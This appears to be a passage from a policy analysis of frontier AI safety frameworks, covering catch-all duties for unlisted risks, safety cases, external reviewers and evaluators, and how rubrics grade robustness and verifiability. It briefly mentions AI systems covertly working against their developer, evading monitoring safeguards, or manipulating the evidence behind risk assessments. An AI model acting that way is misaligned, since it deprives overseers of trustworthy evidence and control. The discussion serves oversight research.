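- Biological weapons account for at most 0.02 percent.
- Cyberattacks account for at most 0.02 percent.
- Loss of control accounts for at most 0.02 percent.
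- Everything else accounts for at most 0.04 percent.

The last claim covers unlisted dangers. When the testers notice that copies of the model sell at the same time, Larkmoor has to show that the risk of a crash fits within the 0.04 percent, add a safeguard, or hold the model back, even if its framework doesn't mention financial crashes. Under a safety case, a new danger counts against approval until the developer has dealt with it, whereas under a catch-all a critic has to prove that the danger is unacceptable.

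The last claim is the hardest to support, because it concerns things nobody has found. One kind of evidence is how thoroughly people have looked. Suppose two teams search for dangers independently. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the dangers on the first team's list, which suggests that it finds about half of all dangers. Its 10 are therefore about half of the total, which is probably about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

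The accuracy of the estimate depends on how independent the teams are. If both had the same training and found the same ten dangers, the estimate would suggest that none were missing, even if there were ten more that neither team was equipped to imagine. A safety case can therefore omit an unknown danger and still look complete. Other evidence helps a little. For example, limits on what the model can access reduce the harm from causes nobody has thought of.

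A reviewer might not notice the omission either. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Assessing Larkmoor's crash would require someone who understands both financial markets and language models, and such people are even rarer. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. If so, reviewers would have to treat much of that evidence as suspect.

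Developers and reviewers also lack a shared standard for a good argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic's old policy included a duty of this kind for one danger. If a model could automate a junior researcher's work, the company would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 rewrite dropped this duty. The company now promises a similar argument only when its appendix on competitors applies.

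### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that such a case could match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

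The details resemble Larkmoor's rewritten clause. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes these steps:

- The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
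- If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

The dissent and the individual vetoes improve on Larkmoor's clause. A dissenter has a reason to look for dangers that the training team left out, and one worried executive can stop a run without persuading the others. The final step on the list makes a newly discovered danger count against the case, as it should. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. 卜 reports that auditors should have enough access to verify a case, but this doesn't establish that they would come from outside the company.

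The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and not to the use of a finished model by staff or customers. They would not cover a danger like Larkmoor's crash, which arises only when many customers use the same model. OpenAI also expects to keep changing them, so an outsider accusing the company of breaking one would first have to establish which version applied.

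By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it had agreed to show an outside assessor some of the documentation. It does not appear to have published a completed case by the start of December, so the public knows what a case should contain but not whether one has ever led an executive to veto a run.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the proposal might not be enough but would be a huge advance on current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

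### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began in February 2026, contain much of what a safety case would, including the evidence about each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way. Unlike a safety case, which has to conclude that the risk is acceptable, a Risk Report can conclude that the risk is high and that Anthropic will proceed anyway.

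Several of the duties around the reports are easy to check. Anthropic has to publish them on schedule, cover its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier, and disclose that each redaction exists. It also has to track any departures from the safeguards it described and report the ones it judges noteworthy, generally in a later report. Finally, it has to revisit some decisions about internal model use that it made between reports, and say whether they still look reasonable.

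A report must have an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, a power the trust has had since April 2026. A review is also mandatory if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. A model that could help design a new chemical weapon but could not automate research would not count as highly capable, so redactions would not trigger a review, however heavy they were. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Its leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are too heavy, although at least 200 employees see the full report and could object.

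Anthropic also selects the reviewers, though it has to consult its board and, since April, get the trust's approval. The policy rules out organisations with a financial stake in Anthropic and reviewers with close personal ties to its staff, and it discourages using teams that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers see everything Anthropic can legally show them, assess whether its redactions were justified, and may publish criticism of the company's conduct if they leave out confidential details.

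The reviewers can't block a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. Their criticism could therefore arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

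Anthropic says it kept the requirement narrow because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, so it is treating the practice as an experiment. Williams and Freund accept that this may be true, but they write that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" for now, and argue that a firm promise to use such organisations would encourage people to found them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could take the choice of reviewers away from individual companies, though its founders would be among the developers it oversees.

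### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who sits among the staff could notice a worry that nobody has written down, and auditors of a general duty usually lack that kind of evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe what each will do:

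| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet final |
| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
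| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI said the assessors would have access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is real access that no law required OpenAI to grant, but it falls short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve the members of some of the teams and choose which employees Apollo interviews. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that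 METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

The more basic problem for a general duty is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may find that a model can hide its intentions, but it won't check whether managers ignored a warning about a danger that their framework doesn't mention.

One of Apollo's terms would be worth copying into Larkmoor's clause. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unflattering.

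Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a contractor that mainly helps a company's own researchers is poorly placed to audit that company.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and thought the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi reports that the stated reason they were fired involved sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and worries that the firings will make other staff more careful about what they tell assessors. OpenAI says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no settled norms for such arrangements yet. It also presents the agreements as a first phase,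 and as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal between the US government and several developers.

By the start of December, OpenAI had made agreements and begun to provide some access. Apollo's four months will not end before March 2027.

### Cost, false alarms, secrecy and staged records

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and that tighter security has significantly delayed research. The working time lost to a default halt depends mostly on how much it stops. Suppose Larkmoor has 40 projects, and each of its 60 events a year leads to a suspension of four working days. If each suspension stops one project, the company loses 240 of its 10,000 project-days, or 2.4 percent. If each suspension stopped the whole company, and no two overlapped, it would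 be closed for 240 of the year's 250 working days. No developer would keep a promise like that for long, so a halt has to be narrow by default and broader only when a review finds a reason.

Most of the 60 events will be harmless. If only one is serious, staff who have dismissed dozens may dismiss that one too, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with the alert in June. Larkmoor could narrow the triggers, but it would then miss more real dangers. A better remedy is for the outside reviewer to plant realistic events without warning. If staff properly investigate 18 out of 20, she has a rough measure of how often the company notices trouble. No framework currently provides such a measure. OpenAI and METR recently ran an exercise to stress-test monitoring, so the idea is not far from current practice.

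Confidentiality limits what the public can learn more than what a reviewer can. Larkmoor could publish the number of events, reviews and missed deadlines without revealing how its models work, but the reasons behind each decision are more sensitive. In July 2026, Anthropic decided to stop sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular staff, because some information was important to the assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely, even inside the company. A reviewer with full access can make up for what the public can't see, but only if she is free to report that the public version omits something important.

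The hardest objection to answer is that people will write their records to satisfy the auditor if they know an auditor will read them. Lawyers will encourage this. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". Any company watching that case has a reason to record its risk decisions in a way that will look good in court.

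Some records are harder to stage than others. A log of a model's actions is made before anyone knows it will matter, and OpenAI's guidelines call for storing such logs in a form nobody can alter. A written dissent also helps, because its author is supposed to disagree. Private interviews can reveal what the minutes omit, provided the reviewer chooses whom to interview.

In the earlier illustrative audit, 85 percent of the companies in breach had a reassuring file. Suppose that only 50 percent of the companies in breach could produce a file that matched the raw logs, the dissent and the interviews, while 95 percent of compliant companies still could. A matching file would then lower the estimated chance of a breach from 10 percent to about 5.5 percent. A passed test of a listed commitment lowers it much further, to 2.3 percent. The benefit of checking for a match would disappear if companies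 learned to make the logs, the dissent and the interviews agree as easily as they now write the minutes.

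## Can a framework score highly on both robustness and verifiability?

A framework can in principle score highly on both robustness and verifiability, because graders judge them mostly by different features of the text, but no published framework has come close. In a detailed study of twelve frameworks, the best overall score was 34 percent, and companies that were more open to new risks were not consistently vaguer or more precise than the others. Graders give little credit for a general duty to act on unlisted dangers, so a company that adds one can lower its score unless it makes the duty easy to check.

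### The GovAI rubric

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) so that governments, researchers and civil society could grade frameworks. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete.

| Category | Criterion | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | A plausible explanation of how the framework keeps risk acceptable, with evidence and expert support |
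| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing and revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Commitments the company has the skills and resources to meet |
| Adherence | Compliance | Clear ownership, incentives, monitoring and oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Enough resources and independence for the staff who carry out the framework |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clear and comprehensive commitments, with reasons |
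| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert reviews of the framework and audits of how the company follows it |

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). An A means that improvements would be marginal, while an F means that almost every part needs work.

A company can earn a good grade for robustness by applying safeguards before a model reaches the threshold that requires them, or by using several methods to find and reduce risks in case one fails. It can also test its framework against a list of worst cases, and keep revising it. A catch-all clause isn't among the indicators of robustness. This is surprising, since Alaga and colleagues want robustness partly because companies may fail to foresee some risks. A generous grader could count a catch-all as a form of redundancy, but Larkmoor's original clause adds no new method of finding or reducing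 risk.

The same clause can score lower on transparency. Alaga and colleagues want commitments to avoid ambiguous terms and to be complete enough for a third party to implement the framework independently. Another company that tried to implement Larkmoor's original catch-all wouldn't know when to act or what to do.

None of the seven criteria is called verifiability, but the assurance category comes closest. It covers whether outsiders can understand the commitments and whether anyone independent checks them. Scores also depend on the grading method. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveys of experts, rounds of grading with a workshop in between, or audits. Experts who read only the published text will see that a catch-all is vague, but an auditor with access to confidential records might find that the company has applied it carefully.

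### Adding scores and multiplying them

Alaga and colleagues advise against giving a framework a single overall grade, since the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. But they accept that readers may combine the grades anyway, and how readers combine them can change which framework ranks higher.

Suppose graders convert the letter grades into points, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and average the points. One framework is very robust but hard to verify, and another is middling on both.

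| Framework | Robustness | Verifiability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Balanced | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.25 |

The balanced and lopsided frameworks tie if graders add the scores for robustness and verifiability, but the balanced one wins if they multiply them. An extra point for robustness raises every company's total by the same amount when graders add. When they multiply, it raises the balanced framework's total by 2.5 points but the lopsided framework's by only one, because outsiders can check so little of what the lopsided one promises.

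One way to justify multiplying the scores is to treat them as percentages. If a framework covers every danger but outsiders can rely on only a quarter of its promises, they can count on protection against 25 percent of the dangers. If another framework covers 62.5 percent of the dangers and outsiders can rely on 62.5 percent of its promises, they can count on protection against about 39 percent. But a company may keep promises that nobody can check, so multiplying may score the first framework too low.

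In a footnote, Alaga and colleagues suggest a possible formula for an overall grade:

(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

They want a formula that discourages low scores and can give some categories more importance than others. Multiplying the weighted categories discourages low scores, but the weights don't affect the ranking. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the weights multiply every framework's score by the same factor. If graders gave robustness a weight of 3 in the example above, the products would rise from 4 and 6.25 to 12 and 18.75, and the balanced framework would still win by the same proportion.

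Weights do affect the ranking if graders use them as exponents. If they square the robustness score, the lopsided framework gets 4² × 1 = 16 and the balanced one gets 2.5² × 2.5 = 15.6, so the lopsided framework ranks slightly higher. If they square the verifiability score instead, the lopsided framework gets only 4 × 1² = 4 and ranks below the balanced one, which still gets 15.6.

The ranking can also depend on how many points an F is worth. A framework with scores of 4 and 1 ties with one that has 2 and 2, because both products are 4. If an F were worth one point and an A five, the first framework would have 5 and 2 and the second 3 and 3, so the first would rank higher, with a product of 10 rather than 9.

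The footnote also doesn't specify how to combine the criteria within a category. If graders average them, a framework that scores 1 on transparency and 4 on external scrutiny gets 2.5 for assurance, so good audits could compensate for vague wording in the score.

### Grading three versions of Larkmoor's framework

Suppose Larkmoor's framework has nine listed commitments, each about as clear as the one on biology. The company considers three versions: the list alone, the list with its original catch-all, and the list with the rewritten catch-all, which requires reviews, names a decision-maker and halts work by default. The scores below are illustrative and use the same 0–4 scale.

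The list alone might score 1 for robustness, because it has some safeguards but no way to handle unlisted dangers. The original catch-all might raise this to 2 if the grader uses the general definition of robustness, which includes unforeseen risks. The rewritten clause might raise it to 3. Its reviews give Larkmoor another way to find dangers, its default halt works as a safety margin, and its 90-day deadline for dealing with new dangers leads to regular revisions. The clause falls short of a 4 because it doesn't require stress tests.

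Transparency scores depend on whether the grader looks at individual clauses or the whole document. Suppose she gives each listed commitment a 3. The original catch-all gets a 1 because its only clear sentence is the last, which says that it replaces no other commitment. The rewritten one gets a 2 because its steps are clear, but it is long and still relies on a judgement about acceptable risk. With nine listed commitments, the average is 3.0 without a catch-all, 2.8 with the original and 2.9 with the rewritten one.

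A grader who looks at the whole document might give the list alone a 2. Each commitment is clear, but the rubric also requires a framework to be comprehensive, and the list doesn't explain how Larkmoor would find or handle dangers that aren't on it. Adding the original catch-all would leave the score at 2, because it mentions other dangers but doesn't explain how Larkmoor would find or handle them. The rewritten clause does explain this, and would raise the score to 3.

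| Version | Robustness | Transparency (average of clauses) | Product | Transparency (whole document) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |
| List and original catch-all | 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2 | 4 |
| List and rewritten catch-all | 3 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 3 | 9 |

If the grader averages the scores of individual clauses, the list alone scores highest on transparency, because Larkmoor loses no points for leaving a subject out. If she grades the whole document, the version with the rewritten catch-all scores highest. Alaga and colleagues recommend giving each framework one grade per criterion, which is closer to grading the whole document.

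Averaging also lets a company hide a vague clause among clear ones. If Larkmoor had only one listed commitment, adding the original catch-all would cut its average from 3 to 2. With 29 listed commitments, the average would still be 2.93. The company could protect its score by adding clear but trivial promises.

A grader who followed the four robustness indicators strictly would give the original catch-all no credit, leaving Larkmoor's robustness score at 1. If she averaged the clauses, the product would then be 2.8, slightly lower than the 3.0 for the list alone, even though Larkmoor would have promised to do more.

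The rewritten clause has the highest product under both methods, but this depends on its robustness score of 3. Someone who doubted that the reviews would catch many unlisted dangers could reasonably give it a lower score.

### How twelve real frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on a much finer set of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers gave each criterion one of seven scores between 0 and 100 percent, then took weighted averages, with equal weight for identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

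Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries with decades of practice.

They also calculated that a company could score 54 percent by adopting the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. They take this as a sign that higher scores are feasible. But they assumed that one company could adopt all these provisions together, so the figure can't be used to show that breadth and precision are compatible.

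Two groups of criteria concern unknown risks. The first covers looking for them before a model is released, for example by having a red team explore the model's behaviour without a fixed list of dangers. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 percent on this, Amazon scored 10 percent, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7 percent each. The second covers finding new risks after release and adding them to risk assessments. Meta scored 63 percent on this, G42 and Cohere scored 25 percent each, and no other company scored more than 10 percent.

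Both groups reward a process for finding new risks, but none of the 65 criteria rewards a general duty to act on them. Larkmoor's original catch-all would probably score zero on both. The rewritten clause should do better because it contains such a process.

Throughout the study, discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two companies revised their frameworks during the study and lost marks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. By August it had removed this commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and its scores fell. Google DeepMind lost marks for a similar change. Its second framework stated that the company's safety cases "will be updated" as it learned more, while its third stated only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

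Careful outside checks can sometimes make up for vague wording. The researchers scored companies' security measures and their safeguards against misuse, and let a strong score for third-party verification replace the score for defining the measures precisely and proving that they work. No company benefited from this rule, because none scored more than 25 percent on outside verification.

### Do openness and precision pull in opposite directions?

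If being open to new risks forced companies to be vague, those that scored well on new risks should have scored badly on precision. The researchers did not test this, but they published enough scores to allow a rough check. The table below compares each company's score for finding and adding new risks after release with three other scores:

- whether it describes the most risk it would accept, at least in words
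- whether it gives numbers for the warning signs that should trigger safeguards
- whether it involves external auditors.

| Company | New risks | Acceptable risk, in words | Numerical triggers | External auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 90% |
| Meta | 63% | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
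| Microsoft | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 5% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 5% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 25% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they always rise together.

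| Correlation with the score for new risks | All twelve companies | Without Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk, in words | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Numerical triggers | −0.43 | −0.30 |
| External auditors | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The result in the first row depends almost entirely on Meta, so it is only weak evidence against a trade-off. The negative correlation for numerical triggers is consistent with a trade-off but fairly weak. With only twelve companies, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.58 in either direction roughly one time in twenty. Only the 0.61 correlation exceeds that threshold, and only slightly.

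Meta's framework still shows that robustness and verifiability can be combined. It scored 75 percent both for adding new risks to its assessments and for describing the risk it won't accept. Its list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Meta also plans regular exercises to look for new threats, allows for "entirely new risk domains", and promises to design new tests when it identifies new ways to cause a catastrophe.

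But Meta's framework is easier to understand than to verify. It has no numerical triggers, and the company scored only 10 percent for external auditors and zero for internal audit. Its process for new risks applies only once a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. The researchers note that this could miss harmful capabilities below that level.

G42 comes closer to combining openness to new risks with outside checks. It scored 90 percent for promising yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. It also tied with Cohere for second place on new risks, though with a score of only 25 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

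Differences in how much effort companies put into these documents also weaken the comparison. A company that writes a long and careful framework may do well on both openness and precision even if the two conflict, because it says more about each. That would push the correlations upwards. A fairer test would follow one company as it added a general duty and check whether the rest of its framework became vaguer. The revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind don't provide this test, since all the changes the researchers list lowered the companies' scores.

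A commitment can also be precise without being verifiable. For full marks on risk tolerance, a company would have to state how much harm it will accept and how likely that harm may be. The researchers give the example of a less than 1 percent chance of more than $500 million in economic damage a year. Such a limit is precise and could cover any danger, named or not. All twelve companies scored zero for this kind of limit. If one of them adopted it, readers would agree on what the company had promised but couldn't tell whether the real chance was 0.5 percent or 2 percent.

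The scores also describe only what companies write, which isn't always what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report even though it had promised in its framework to share its test results. A company with good private practices but a sparse framework would score too low. The researchers also judged only whether a company described its methods, not whether the methods were good, so a threshold could earn marks for precision even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model.

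Scorers also have to judge whether a company has "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion, which is the difference between 25 and 50 percent. Two researchers reviewed every score, and the team published its reasons so that others could disagree. Finally, the frameworks have changed since the study, which covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

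### What the Summer 2026 index rewards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, uses evidence up to 3 June and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is their safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. A company can therefore offset a poor grade in one area with a good one in another.

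No company's overall grade was higher than a C+. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. This is the same order as in the SaferAI study, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the index borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this area, although the experts did their own grading.

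The grades also show how much a high score depends on the standard. Anthropic's framework got a B− from the experts and 34 percent from SaferAI. The experts graded a newer version, but the two groups also had different ideas of what makes a framework good.

The index rewards both a broad search for risks and precise responses to them. Its indicator for identifying risks covers research reviews, red teaming and varied threat modelling. Its indicator for analysing risks measures whether companies turn abstract limits into "concrete, measurable thresholds". The experts praised Anthropic's definitions, risk levels and threat modelling, as well as Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels. In the separate area of risk assessment, one expert complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to cover.

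The recommendations put more emphasis on precision. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It also wants OpenAI's thresholds to be externally enforceable, and wants the company to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. None of the main recommendations asks a company to adopt a general duty to act on unlisted risks.

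Measurable thresholds would help outsiders check listed commitments but would do little to address unlisted dangers. If companies responded by dropping every promise they couldn't measure, their frameworks would become easier to verify but less robust. Deadlines like those in Larkmoor's rewritten clause would avoid this, because outsiders can check whether a company met them whatever the danger is.

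The institute also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The experts found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. They also found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

Removing the override completely could make OpenAI's framework less robust in one situation. If the group approved a model but the chief executive was seriously worried about a danger that nobody had listed, he would have to let the release go ahead. A one-way rule would avoid this by letting leaders add restrictions but not remove any the group had recommended. Outsiders with access to the group's recommendations could check whether leaders had followed the rule by comparing the recommendations with the leaders' decisions, without having to judge whether the risk was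 acceptable.
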